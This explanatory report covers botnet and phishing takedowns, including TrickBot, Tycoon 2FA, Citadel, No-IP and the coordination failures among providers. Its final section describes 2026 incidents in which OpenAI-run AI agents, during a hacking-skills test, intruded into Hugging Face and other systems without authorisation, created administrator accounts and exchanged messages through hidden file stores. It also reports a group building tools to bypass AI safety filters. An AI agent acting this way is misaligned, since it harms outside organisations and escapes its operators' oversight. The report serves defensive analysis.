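Someone else attacked the botnet first, on 22 September, by sending infected computers a false configuration. It replaced the control server's address with each computer's own address, so the computers could no longer contact the criminals. The operators repaired this within a day, and a similar attack followed on 1 October. The Washington Post, quoting US officials, attributed the operation to US Cyber Command, part of the US military. CrowdStrike's *WIZARD SPIDER Update* (2020) reported almost 10,000 downloads of the false configuration, or about 1% of a botnet of a million computers, and described the damage as a short-term setback.

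Microsoft obtained its court order on 6 October and announced it on 12 October. Outside experts doubted the order would work. Paul Vixie of Farsight Security, an internet security company, told Bajak that "it won't scale" because too many of the servers were in countries that wouldn't cooperate.

The security company Intel 471 ran software that imitated infected computers to see which control servers answered. On the day of Microsoft's announcement, 19 did. TrickBot's operators were then giving infected computers 50 addresses, only four of which appeared in Microsoft's court papers. The botnet also had backups that no registrar could suspend, using the anonymity network Tor and EmerDNS, a decentralised domain name system. In *Recent Trickbot disruption operation likely to have only short-term impact* (2020), Intel 471 therefore predicted that the operators would recover, and that only police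 action was likely to stop them.

That prediction seemed correct two days later, when the Emotet botnet began installing TrickBot on new computers and the operators added 15 server addresses to one of TrickBot's configuration files. In Intel 471's *That was quick* (2020), an executive at the company called cybercriminals "students of takedowns" and warned that they learn from each failed attempt which weaknesses to fix.

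Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* reports that the company and its partners initially identified 69 Trickbot servers and disabled 62 of them. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their owners. The operators then tried to add 59 new servers, and the defenders disabled 58. By 18 October, the defenders had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%.

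Microsoft said it had found new servers, identified their hosting providers, chosen a legal method and disabled the servers, all in under three hours. One provider acted less than six minutes after Microsoft notified it. Microsoft went back to court several times for further orders (in other cases a court monitor can approve such additions). It also got results outside the United States, where the orders had no force. Microsoft gave these times as examples of what it could do and didn't report an average. It had also done most of the work before the three hours began, by spending years mapping the botnet.

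Intel 471 soon confirmed much of this, reporting on 20 October that none of the 16 control servers listed in the newest copy of TrickBot responded, although a few others still worked in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan. By 6 November it could find no working control servers, according to its *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020). This is better evidence than Microsoft's own percentage because Intel 471 had predicted little effect. But it doesn't show how much Microsoft contributed, because Cyber Command had attacked the same botnet.

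The operators, however, switched to another of their programs, BazarLoader, and ransomware attacks continued. A new version of TrickBot appeared on 9 November, six days after the election. In February 2021, TrickBot topped a monthly ranking of the most common malware for the first time, according to Check Point's *February 2021's Most Wanted Malware* (2021). Police had taken down its rival Emotet the month before, which probably helped. TrickBot was first again in November 2021, when Check Point found it at 5% of organisations worldwide.

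TrickBot ended for other reasons. US authorities arrested two alleged developers in 2021, but the botnet stayed active all year. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot* (2022) reported no new campaigns after 28 December 2021 and suggested that the operators had moved to newer malware because antivirus software recognised TrickBot too easily. On 24 February 2022 the researcher Vitali Kremez announced that TrickBot had shut down. He told The Record that the Conti ransomware gang had recruited several of TrickBot's leading members (*TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity*, 2022).

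Chat logs leaked in 2022 showed that Conti and TrickBot had overlapping leaders, and that Russian authorities left Conti alone as long as it avoided Russian targets, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The sceptics were therefore right about the long term, but they underestimated how much Microsoft could do in the four weeks it had said it cared about.

### How many servers are live at once?

Microsoft's removal times are easier to judge when combined with the speed at which the operators replaced their servers. If both stay roughly constant, a simple rule from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number of servers working at any moment:

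average live servers = new servers per day × average lifetime in days

Suppose criminals set up ten new servers a day:

| Average lifetime | Calculation | Average live servers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 × 0.0042 | 0.04 |
| 3 hours | 10 × 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 3 days | 10 × 3 | 30 |
| 11.5 days | 10 × 11.5 | 115 |

These inputs are illustrative. The three-hour figure is a good result from the TrickBot operation, and the 11.5-day figure comes from phishing domains rather than servers. Ten new servers a day is plausible for a determined group. TrickBot's operators had added 59 by 18 October, which is about five a day if they started at the court order, or about ten if they started only after Microsoft's announcement.

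An average of 1.25 live servers may be enough to keep a botnet running, because it may need only one. If criminals set up ten servers a day at regular intervals, one every 2.4 hours, and each lasts exactly three hours, at least one is always working. To create gaps, the defenders would have to remove each server in less than 2.4 hours. TrickBot's operators had a further difficulty, because a new server is useless until the infected computers learn its address.

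The lifetime in the formula must also include the time before anyone detects the server. If defenders need two days to find each server and three hours to remove it, an average of about 21 servers are live. Cutting the removal time from three hours to six minutes would reduce that to 20, while finding servers in one day instead of two would reduce it to 11. Once providers respond within hours, defenders gain more from finding servers earlier than from asking providers to remove them faster.

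The other way to lower the total is to slow the supply of malicious domains. Nosyk and colleagues compared the number of these domains at different registrars with what those registrars offered. Registrars that let customers create accounts or buy domains automatically, through software, had about five times as many malicious domains as those that did not, other things being equal. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and restrictions on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. These are correlations, and criminals refused by one registrar may go to another.

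Removal speed, by contrast, had almost no connection with which registrars phishers used. The researchers suggest that even a short-lived domain can earn back its cost, which is consistent with about half of the malicious domains in the study costing $2 or less.

### Tycoon 2FA, RedVDS and Lumma

The action against Tycoon 2FA in March 2026 was broader than the one against TrickBot, and several companies measured what happened afterwards. Tycoon 2FA rented out phishing kits, starting at $120 for ten days. Its fake login pages passed everything a victim typed to the real website and stole the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in. The criminal renting the kit could then get into the account even if it required a code as well as a password.

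Microsoft's *Defending the gates* describes how a US court order allowed the company to seize 330 active domains, including control panels and fake login pages. Microsoft worked for the first time through Europol's Cyber Intelligence Extension Programme, which brings companies into police operations. Police in six countries seized other infrastructure. Cloudflare, which provides network services to websites, took down parts of the criminal service that the US court couldn't reach. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, helped trace stolen money.

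The 330 seized domains were a small part of what the service had used. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* describes a special report to national response teams with 25,206 entries for domains linked to Tycoon 2FA since 2023. Many of those domains were probably out of use by the time of the seizure, so the two totals don't show how much of the working service it missed. But customers who had gone through thousands of domains already knew how to get more.

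CrowdStrike saw Tycoon 2FA's activity fall to about a quarter of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March, then return to normal shortly afterwards, according to SecurityWeek. CrowdStrike also found at least 30 suspected phishing incidents between 4 and 6 March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tycoon2FA Phishing Service Resumes Activity Post-Takedown*. The email security company Barracuda's figures from a month after the takedown were more favourable. Attacks had fallen by 77%, though more than two million a month remained, according to Kelly's article *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out*.

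A third set of figures helps to reconcile them. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* counts phishing attempts against Microsoft customers who log in through Okta, a company that manages logins:

| Company | What it measured | Before the takedown | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Daily activity, including hacked cloud accounts it dealt with | Early 2026 level | About 25% on 4–5 March, then back to the early 2026 level |
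| Barracuda | Attacks | About 9 million a month, implied by the 77% fall | Over 2 million a month |
| Okta | Phishing attempts | 885 in the month before | 1,470 from the takedown to the end of March; 631 in April |

Okta's numbers rose in March and fell in April, so CrowdStrike may have measured the quick recovery and Barracuda the later decline. The two companies also have different customers and count different things, so each could be right about its own data. In Okta's data, however, most of the decline came before the takedown. Attempts fell by 92% between July 2025, when there were 11,199, and the month before the seizure. The lower number in April may just continue that trend.

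A fall in Tycoon 2FA attacks doesn't necessarily mean less phishing. Barracuda found that rival kits such as Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy became more active, and that criminals were reusing Tycoon 2FA's code under other names. Stolen cookies could also remain valid after the domains were gone, so some criminals kept access to accounts they had already broken into. A company that counts only attacks with Tycoon 2FA's usual features would record a criminal's switch to another kit as a success.

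Microsoft accepts that customers move from one service to another, but argues that repeated takedowns make the business more expensive and risky. For example, it says Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell to its investigators, who had to use an intermediary. The refusal is some evidence that the operator was worried. It may also make the next investigation take longer, because Microsoft relies on test purchases for evidence.

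In the same article, Microsoft claims that the computer-rental service RedVDS lost more than 95% of its infrastructure after the legal action of January 2026. The figure resembles the 94% for TrickBot but is much harder to check. Microsoft published the number of TrickBot servers, how many it had disabled and how many were replacements, and Intel 471 tested servers itself. For RedVDS, Microsoft gives only the percentage, without saying how many machines or domains the service had in January or whether the 95% accounts for new ones. A service that lost 95 of its 100 original servers and rented 95 others would be as large as before.

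The volume of Tycoon 2FA phishing emails is one indirect test of how the action against RedVDS affected its customers. Microsoft says that criminals used RedVDS's computers together with Tycoon 2FA to send phishing emails, and that disrupting one service can weaken others. Yet the email security company Proofpoint saw more than three million Tycoon 2FA messages in February, the month after the action, according to The Hacker News' *Europol-Led Operation Takes Down Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Linked to 64,000 Attacks* (2026). Many of the people sending those messages evidently had other computers to use, although RedVDS itself may well have lost nearly everything.

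The outcome is least certain for the Lumma malware, whose domains Microsoft and its partners seized in May 2025. Microsoft's later copyright notices against new servers show that the operators tried to rebuild, but the notices don't show how many of those servers worked, for how long, or how many computers they infected.

Arrests might do more than seizures to keep a service from returning, but the record is mixed. Microsoft says its recent operations led to arrests in Egypt and Nigeria, and police have arrested the developer of RaccoonO365, a phishing service. But after the arrests of TrickBot's alleged developers, the people who were still free kept the botnet running for months. Microsoft has named Saad Fridi, who it believes lives in Pakistan, as the main developer of Tycoon 2FA, another phishing service.

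## Where does coordination between providers fail, and who is harmed?

A fake bank page can stay online for days after one company finds it because a different company was hired to remove it. Better communication could fix that, but other failures are harder to fix or do more damage. Defenders have seized one another's sinkholes, some providers refuse to cooperate with anyone, and in 2014 a court order against malware cut off 1.8 million innocent customers.

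### Takedown companies that didn't share their lists

Many banks pay specialist companies to get phishing pages removed. In 2008 these companies said they usually removed pages within a few hours, but researchers found that pages stayed up for a few days on average. To find out why, Moore and Clayton (2008) examined six months of phishing page lists from several sources, including two takedown companies, in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*.

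The two companies gave their lists to Moore and Clayton but not to each other. Suppose company A found a page imitating a bank that had hired company B. A had no contract with that bank, so it did nothing, and B didn't know the page existed. Because the researchers had both lists, they could check which company knew about each page, when it found out and how long the page stayed online.

Phishing pages stayed up about five days longer when the company responsible for removing them never learned about them, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, the researchers' own summary. When the company found a page later than somebody else did, the average delay was two days. In Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, Moore says the responsible company didn't know about more than a third of the pages imitating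 its client banks.

The researchers estimated that these delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They had lists from only two companies, so the total for the industry could be higher. They called their model "rough and ready", and it estimates money at risk rather than money stolen. Sharing might also have saved less than the full five days, because the pages a professional company misses may be harder to remove for other reasons.

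Moore and Clayton wanted takedown companies to share their raw lists, as antivirus companies had shared malware samples since the early 1990s, but the takedown companies wanted to be paid for this. Eric Olson, a vice-president at one of them, Cyveillance, argued that compulsory sharing would let weak companies profit from strong ones' investment, and that the best would leave the business. In a comment on Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?*, a reader from another company, PhishLabs, said that internet providers supplied some of the data under contracts that often forbade sharing it.

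To meet Olson's objection, the researchers proposed a club in which companies that gained more than they gave would pay a finder's fee. In their example, companies A and B each serve a bank that faces 500 fake pages. A finds 200 fakes of B's client that B missed, and B finds 100 fakes of A's client that A missed, so B pays A for the difference of 100. A trusted third party would combine the lists and could add a few invented addresses to catch any company that copied from the shared list and claimed to have found the pages itself.

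Moore couldn't persuade the companies to share. abuse.ch now uses a similar incentive for malware data: regular contributors can earn free access, while other commercial users may have to pay. In recent work on phishing, Nosyk and colleagues suggested that registrars may already read public blocklists, but Lim and colleagues found that some lists lag days behind others. Neither study repeated the 2008 comparison between takedown companies, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

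### Citadel, 2013: defenders seize other defenders' domains

Sharing information is harder when an operation has to stay secret. In spring 2012 Microsoft took legal action against dozens of botnets that used the Zeus banking malware. The Dutch security company Fox-IT accused Microsoft of publishing information that researchers had shared in confidence, and of damaging investigations in the United States, Europe and Asia. Fox-IT predicted that researchers would share less in future.

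In an interview with Krebs on Security (2012), Richard Boscovich of Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit replied that he couldn't have told everyone about the case because a bigger group is more likely to leak. Microsoft was also asking a court to act without warning the defendants, and he said a judge might refuse if 30 or 40 people already knew. He added that Microsoft's partners had described the information as their own or as freely shared, and that a private company can't know which criminal investigations are under way.

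The Zeus operation also took several hundred domains that abuse.ch had already sinkholed. Afterwards, abuse.ch set up a private register of sinkholes that police and security organisations could use to avoid a repeat.

It happened again in June 2013, when Microsoft, working with the FBI and financial companies, used an order from a federal court in North Carolina to cut off 1,462 Citadel botnets. Citadel was malware that recorded what people typed, including bank passwords. According to The Register's *Microsoft borks botnet takedown in Citadel snafu* (2013), which quotes abuse.ch's account, Microsoft seized more than 4,000 domains, including more than 300 that abuse.ch was already sinkholing. The founder of abuse.ch asked other sinkhole operators about their losses and put the total at nearly 1,000 domains, about a quarter of those seized.

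Seizing those domains did nothing to the criminals, who had already lost them, but it hurt the owners of the infected computers. abuse.ch had been passing its sinkhole data to the Shadowserver Foundation, which warned the affected networks. After the seizure, abuse.ch could no longer pass on data from those domains.

The response team for Janet, the British academic network, warned its members about the same problem in Jisc's *Citadel/Zeus sinkholes* (2013). It said they might receive fewer infection reports in the coming weeks, and that a drop might only mean researchers could no longer see the infections. This independently confirms that the researchers lost sinkholes, but the estimate of 1,000 domains comes from abuse.ch alone.

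In iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*, Boscovich answered that Microsoft's first priority was to help victims quickly. He promised to share data from Microsoft's sinkhole with more researchers and to improve coordination in future operations. Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) reported that nearly 1.3 million internet addresses had contacted the sinkhole in one week and that the company was working to get the data to Shadowserver. If it did so quickly, victims may have missed only a few weeks of warnings. Neither statement explained why Microsoft had seized the researchers' domains or indicated whether it had checked abuse.ch's register.

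abuse.ch's founder had a second complaint. Microsoft's servers sent infected computers a new configuration file, which let them reach antivirus websites again and replaced the criminals' backup addresses with Microsoft's. This probably helped the victims, but it also changed settings on their computers without asking them, which he thought might be illegal in many countries. Microsoft found the most infections in Germany, where an American judge's permission carries little weight.

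A register of sinkholes is a good remedy because it requires little trust. A company planning a seizure can check its list of targets against the register without revealing the plan to every researcher. Microsoft had improved on this by 2020, when the Necurs order exempted researchers' domains and staff from Shadowserver and Bitsight worked with Microsoft at its offices during the operation, according to Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet*.

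Interference with police investigations is harder to prevent. Dark Reading's *Controversy Erupts Over Microsoft's Recent Takedown Of A Zeus Botnet* describes a code of conduct from the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers. The code tells defenders to consider before a takedown whether they would endanger an investigation. They can't know this without help from the police, who may not be allowed to tell them.

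### No-IP, June 2014

In the Zeus and Citadel cases, Microsoft mostly seized domains that only criminals and researchers used. CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014) points out that the public therefore had little reason to complain. The No-IP seizure gave the public more reason to complain because ordinary users also relied on those domains.

No-IP, a company in Reno, Nevada, provides fixed names for computers whose internet addresses keep changing, as they do on many home internet connections. A customer gets a hostname, such as one ending in no-ip.biz, and No-IP updates the address it points to. People use the service to reach their security cameras or home servers, but criminals also used it so that infected computers could find their control server even after its address changed.

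On 19 June 2014 Microsoft sued two alleged malware authors and No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks, in a federal court in Nevada. *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* (Boscovich, 2014) reported that Microsoft had detected the malware more than 7.4 million times in a year, and that when the malware used a dynamic DNS service, it used No-IP 93% of the time.

Microsoft identified about 18,400 malicious hostnames, but a registry can't redirect a single hostname, because it lists only the name servers for a whole domain. Microsoft therefore asked a court for control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft's name servers would send the malicious hostnames to a sinkhole and give the normal answer for all the others. The court agreed on 26 June without hearing from No-IP.

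No-IP's chief executive was served with the order at his family home at 7 a.m. on 30 June. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014) that Microsoft had never raised its concerns with the company before. Microsoft's servers couldn't handle No-IP's usual traffic of billions of look-ups a day. Nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million customers couldn't reach their websites or devices, according to No-IP's *Update* (2014).

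Microsoft announced the next morning that it had fixed the error, but No-IP disputed this. On 2 July Microsoft agreed to have the registries return the domains. No-IP got 22 back that day and the last one on 3 July, and it expected everything to work again within another day.

The companies announced a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft blamed the outage on a "technical error" and accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part in the crimes. Vitalwerks agreed that the hostnames controlling malware should stay permanently disabled. The other terms are confidential, according to No-IP's *Update to Microsoft Takedown*.

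A No-IP press release (2014) describes two customers affected by the outage. One was a student whose game went on sale in Apple's app store just as the outage began. The game didn't work, players gave it bad reviews, and Apple took almost a week to approve an update. The other used cameras to check on his elderly father, which helped his father live more independently. No-IP chose these examples for publicity, but they show why an outage of a few days can matter.

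The seizure also hurt criminals and spies. In Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains, disrupts cybercriminal and nation state APT malware*, the security company Kaspersky estimated that it affected at least a quarter of the espionage groups the company was tracking. But Microsoft repeated its mistake from the Citadel case by also taking two hostnames that Kaspersky was sinkholing to warn victims.

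Microsoft justified its approach by saying security companies had published numerous reports of abuse and No-IP hadn't done enough about it. No-IP said it answered abuse reports within 24 hours, and that only about 2,000 of the listed hostnames were still active when Microsoft took over. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, a security company not involved in the case, called No-IP "very responsive". Ullrich, of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, noted that there was no established standard for how quickly a provider must handle abuse or how much crime on its service is too much. Microsoft could therefore call No-IP's record negligent while No-IP defended it as good practice.

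Microsoft had filtered a whole domain successfully before. In its 2012 case against the Nitol botnet, it took control of 3322.org, a Chinese service similar to No-IP. Krebs on Security quotes Boscovich on how Microsoft and Nominum, a company that makes name-server software, blocked only the malicious subdomains:

| | 3322.org, 2012 | No-IP, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Names Microsoft wanted to block | 70,000 | About 18,400 |
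| Total names affected by the transfer | 2.75 million | Nearly 5 million |
| Share that Microsoft called malicious | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Provider's response to abuse reports | Known for ignoring them | Disputed |
| Effect on other customers | Names kept working, according to Microsoft | Names stopped working for two to four days |

The 2012 case may have made Microsoft overconfident. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought the plan for No-IP could have worked if Microsoft had had enough server capacity. It also criticised what Microsoft told the judge. Microsoft promised to let traffic through to any harmless subdomains, "if there are any such sub-domains at all", though No-IP had more than 18 million users of its free service. A judge who knew that number might well have asked what would happen if the filter failed. (The author of EFF's article used No-IP to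 help his parents with their computer and was among those cut off.)

Microsoft would have prevented the outage if it had warned No-IP. The court could have ordered No-IP to keep the case secret and to redirect the 18,400 hostnames itself. No-IP controlled each hostname separately, so the other 5 million could have stayed where they were. The settlement supports this, because once Microsoft showed No-IP its evidence, the company took "immediate corrective action" that let Microsoft identify victims.

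Microsoft had argued that the botnets' operators would move to another service if they heard of the case. As EFF replied, that was a reason to keep the case secret from the operators, but not from No-IP. If Microsoft thought No-IP might warn the operators, it could still have taken over one domain first to test whether its own servers could cope, and most customers would have noticed nothing.

### Providers that defenders can't reach

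No-IP was willing to help, but bulletproof hosts such as Virtualine refuse, and customers pay them more to stay online despite complaints. An abuse report to such a host may even warn the criminal.

When a provider won't cooperate, defenders usually go to a company it depends on. 3322.org, a domain run by a Chinese company, had a reputation for ignoring abuse reports, according to CircleID's *Nitol and 3322.org Takedown by Microsoft* (2012). Because the domain ended in .org, a court could order the American registry to redirect it without the Chinese company's help.

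A registry can also drop a bad registrar. In 2013 NASK, the registry for Poland's .pl domains, ended its contract with the registrar Domain Silver after other attempts to solve the problem had failed. CERT Polska (2013) had examined 641 domains registered through the company and classed 404 as malicious, including 179 used to control botnets. The only active domain it considered harmless was the registrar's own website. Domain Silver needed NASK's permission to sell .pl names, so ending the contract stopped it from selling more. A host that rents out servers doesn't need a registry's permission, so defenders have to persuade other networks to stop exchanging traffic with it, which protects only the networks that agree.

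National borders create a similar gap. The court order against Citadel covered only infrastructure in the United States, and foreign partners cut off the other half of the botnets. Microsoft (2013) says it gave foreign response teams information so that they could act "at their discretion". That worked fairly well against Citadel, but nobody could have made those partners act.

The Necurs botnet shows how much a few registries can matter. Its algorithm could generate about 336,000 domain names under .ru, .su and .ir in 25 months, or roughly 440 a day. Shadowserver reported voluntary action by 22 country-code registries but did not name them. If the .ru, .su and .ir registries had all refused, the criminals would still have had hundreds of names available each day, even if every other registry had cooperated.

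Even cooperative registrars are hard to coordinate because there are so many of them. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners flagged as malicious. The domains first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, which combines the results of many scanners. The study classed 1.36 million of them as created by attackers, mainly because they were less than three years old and not among the most popular websites.

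Of these attack domains with a known registrar, ten companies accounted for 59.2% and 4,464 others for the remaining 40.8%. GNAME.COM, Dynadot, Namesilo and Namecheap together had more than 36%. Over the five months, registrars outside the top ten averaged at most about 124 attack domains each, compared with about 80,000 for those in the top ten. Persuading one small registrar to improve its procedures would therefore achieve very little, but ignoring all the small ones would leave two-fifths of the attack domains unaddressed.

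Mashood and Nabeel conclude that stricter policies at the ten registrars that sell the most attack domains could substantially reduce the number of these domains. That is a sensible place to start, but the study doesn't show that these registrars are careless. It doesn't compare attack domains with total sales, so they may just sell more domains than others. Attackers could also move to one of the other 4,464 registrars, though they might pay more or find it harder to buy in bulk.

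The study also found that 77.9% of the attack domains belonged to "batches", meaning at least five domains bought through the same registrar on the same day. This figure probably overstates how often one attacker bought many domains at once. At a registrar with more than 100,000 attack domains, five unrelated criminals could easily buy domains on the same day. The largest batches, such as the 2,168 domains registered through Namesilo on 6 February 2026, are stronger evidence of bulk buying by one attacker.

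Hosting was also concentrated. Nearly 588,000 attack domains used Cloudflare's network and about 219,000 used Amazon's. This concentration can mislead defenders because many websites put Cloudflare between their server and their visitors. Looking up such a domain shows Cloudflare's address instead of the address of the server with the malicious content. A defender has to identify the real host behind Cloudflare, and that host may ignore abuse reports.

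A few domains get most of the traffic, so defenders don't have to close every gap at once. The median attack domain in the study had 493 recorded look-ups, while the busiest had more than 2.1 billion. Mashood and Nabeel recommend sinkholing the busiest domains first. Look-ups are only a rough measure of harm, since one stolen company password can do more harm than thousands of visits to a fake shop, but they are a better measure than the number of domains.

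### Free services that few users pay for

Many networks learn about their infected computers from Shadowserver, but nearly everyone leaves others to fund it. It depended largely on Cisco's money until Cisco withdrew its funding in 2020, when police, registries and response teams in more than a hundred countries were relying on it.

Shadowserver survived and now reports to almost twice as many national response teams as it did in March 2020. Its membership scheme, the Alliance, makes it less dependent on any one sponsor. But Shadowserver costs about $4.8 million a year to run, at the 2025 rate. To cover that, it would need 20 diamond partners paying the minimum of $250,000 each, or 480 bronze partners paying $10,000 each.

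The takedown companies of 2008 worried that competitors would use their data without contributing. Shadowserver deliberately lets people use its data this way, because a network that can't or won't pay still has infected computers that attack others. Charging everyone would probably reduce the number of victims it could warn. National governments would be a logical source of regular funding, since their response teams receive the data, but Shadowserver would then have to protect its independence from them.

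Some data would still reach victims if Shadowserver closed. In the Necurs case, Microsoft and Bitsight also distributed data from their sinkholes. But Bitsight's service was commercial, and Microsoft's covered only operations Microsoft took part in. A small network owner would have to find out about each source separately.

### When several providers acted together

Recent operations show that large companies can coordinate well when each controls something the criminals need. *Microsoft, Google took down $66 million cybercrime marketplace that sold virtual machines* (Cawley, 2026) describes one such operation from September 2026. Cawley credits "signal sharing", which generally means that companies tell each other about suspicious accounts and activity. The takedown companies refused to do this in 2008. Microsoft and Google compete in cloud computing, but neither gains much by keeping quiet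 about a criminal abusing both.

The YAM Store case of October 2026 involved a wider range of partners. YAM Store was a Chinese-language marketplace where criminals could buy hacked or fraudulently opened Microsoft and Google accounts. Two related services, CoGUI and Iron Man, supplied fake websites and messages. The three had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft customers alone since January, according to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026).

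The investigation began in 2025, when Japanese police told Microsoft about phishing messages aimed at people in Japan. Together they traced several campaigns to the same infrastructure, which led them to YAM Store. The security company Resecurity helped infiltrate the sites. Microsoft then worked with Japan's National Police Agency and the health sector's ISAC to obtain a US court order for the domains. Microsoft also disabled more than 20,000 accounts connected to YAM Store.

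The partners had different information and powers, so they had good reasons to work together. The Japanese police saw the victims, and Microsoft could see how criminals were using its services. Microsoft could also close its own accounts without asking another provider, which avoided the biggest risk of the No-IP operation. Greig doesn't mention any action by Google, although YAM Store sold Google accounts too. If Google did nothing, criminals who had already bought those accounts could keep using them.

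It is too early to know how long the effects will last, since TrickBot and Tycoon 2FA also looked badly damaged at first. The previous month's action against EvilTokens, an AI-powered criminal service, had the advantage of arrests. Microsoft used a court order to take the service offline and worked with British police to arrest the people allegedly behind it. Microsoft couldn't have arrested anyone itself, and the police would have found it harder to remove the service quickly on their own.

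## How were AI misuse and runaway AI agents stopped in 2025 and 2026?

The people behind EvilTokens used AI to commit fraud, and Microsoft stopped them much as it had stopped earlier phishing services, with a court order and help from the police. In other cases in 2026, AI agents with no criminal behind them got into other organisations' systems while working on tasks that didn't require it, and the company running them sometimes found out weeks later. The registrars, sinkhole operators and blocklist operators that act against criminals are not known to have helped stop these agents.

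### When people misused AI services

In late 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group used stolen keys to get into Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling access to OpenAI's models. A key works like a password that a customer's software sends with every request. The group's developers also built tools to bypass the service's safety filters. According to slides published by NCSL, an association of US state legislatures, the resulting abusive images targeted women, minority groups, celebrities and children.

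Microsoft runs the AI service, so it could revoke the group's access itself, but it needed a court order for the group's own website. In December 2024 a federal court in Virginia allowed Microsoft to seize a site "instrumental" to the scheme and to disrupt any other infrastructure it found, as Pierluigi Paganini reported for Security Affairs. Microsoft announced the case in January 2025 in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, and named the main developers of the tools the following month in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*.

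eWeek's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI* credits Microsoft's action with disrupting the group. Revoking the keys probably did more to stop the images than seizing the website, because Azure OpenAI refuses any request without a valid key. But the group could steal another customer's keys and set up a new site. Microsoft also prepared to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad.

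EvilTokens made money from device code phishing. The criminal starts logging in on their own device, which produces a short code, and persuades the victim to type that code into the real login page. The service then sends the criminal's device a token, a digital pass to the victim's account. The criminal never needs the password, and a second login step doesn't help because the victim completes it. In The CyberWire's *Eviltokens*, Jamie Levy of the security company Huntress said the criminals could draft a wire-fraud email within minutes of capturing a token.

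Microsoft announced its action on 22 September 2026, according to its *The Digital Crimes Unit*. AI made the fraud faster, but the operators still depended on ordinary infrastructure. Levy said the tokens passed through Railway, a commercial cloud platform, so an abuse report to Railway was another possible way to interrupt the fraud.

### When agents acted without authorisation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran the agents in the three cases below. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and data, Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and DSEwiki is a German wiki for software developers.

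| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | DSEwiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI; outside researchers also found it and published it on 4 September |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August | Before the researchers published; date unclear |
| When OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September | Unclear |
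| Who stopped it | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI later shut down the agents | Nobody, as far as is known; the government closed the portal on 15 September | Unclear |
| Part played by a registrar, sinkhole operator or blocklist | No record found | No record found | No record found |
| Part played by an outside cloud provider | Two services hosted the agents' files or tools; no record that either stopped them | No record found | No record found |

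### Hugging Face: the victim acted first

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses an AI model to sort security alerts. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, closed the flaws the agents had used and reported the attack to the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it.

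Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions for the investigation, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. The filters couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. An arrangement for verified defenders could solve this problem.

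When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day, according to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison dates this contact to 16 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating unusual activity on its internal systems, which a monitoring tool had flagged at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 17:37, staff began stopping the test of hacking skills that the agents were taking. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, called "Organization 1" in OpenAI's report, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

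Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies compared these traces and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. They might have done so four days earlier if Hugging Face had published the account name in its first disclosure. Defenders routinely share such technical traces for malware, for example on abuse.ch's ThreatFox. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July. By then the police had a complaint about an unknown attacker, and The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw it.

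OpenAI controlled the machines the agents ran on, but still needed time to shut everything down. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff disabled 311 file stores the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. An outside defender would have had a much harder time finding every copy.

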